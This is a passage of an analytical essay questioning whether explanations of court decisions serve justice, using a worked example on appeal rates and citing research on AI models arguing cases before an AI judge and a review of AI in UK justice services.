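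The researchers present the result as a way for courts to strengthen trust and perceived legitimacy. This view has some merit. Appeals take time and money, and a person who understands why she lost may avoid a hopeless one. Giving people reasons also shows them respect, which they may value whether or not it changes what they do.

But nothing in the reported results shows that the imagined decision was right, so they can't show that people were right to accept it. Suppose courts decide 1,000 cases against people and get 100 of them wrong. Without explanations, 40% of the losers appeal, and with explanations 30% do, whether or not the court was wrong in their case. If every justified appeal succeeds, the results are:

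| | Needless appeals | Wrong decisions corrected | Wrong decisions left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 360 | 40 | 60 |
| With explanations | 270 | 30 | 70 |

The explanations prevent 90 needless appeals and leave ten more people with a wrong decision. They do more harm than good if leaving one wrong decision in place is worse than nine needless appeals, which seems likely when someone's home or liberty is at stake. A better explanation would encourage the 100 people who wrongly lost to appeal and discourage the 900 who rightly lost.

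The experiment gives little reason to expect that. UCD Smurfit School reports that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. A courteous but false explanation might therefore have earned nearly as much trust. Researchers could test this by putting a factual mistake in half of the imagined cases and mentioning the mistaken fact in the explanation. If explanations help people contest decisions, participants should be more inclined to appeal in those cases and less inclined in the others.

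Appeals may matter more in courts that use AI. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) describes an experiment based on real appeal cases from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States. AI models argued each side before another model acting as judge. The researchers varied which model argued each side and found that the quality of the arguments significantly influenced the outcome. The contest was simulated, and human judges also respond to good advocacy. Still, someone who lost because the other side could afford a better system would need to appeal, and an accurate explanation of how the AI judge weighed the arguments might wrongly persuade her that her case was weak.

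How people respond when the case is their own remains unknown, at least in the UK. The Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* (July 2026) found no study of how individuals were affected when a UK justice service used AI to sort, advise on or decide their cases. Existing evaluations mostly relied on the people operating the systems to report whether they were satisfied and how much time they had saved.
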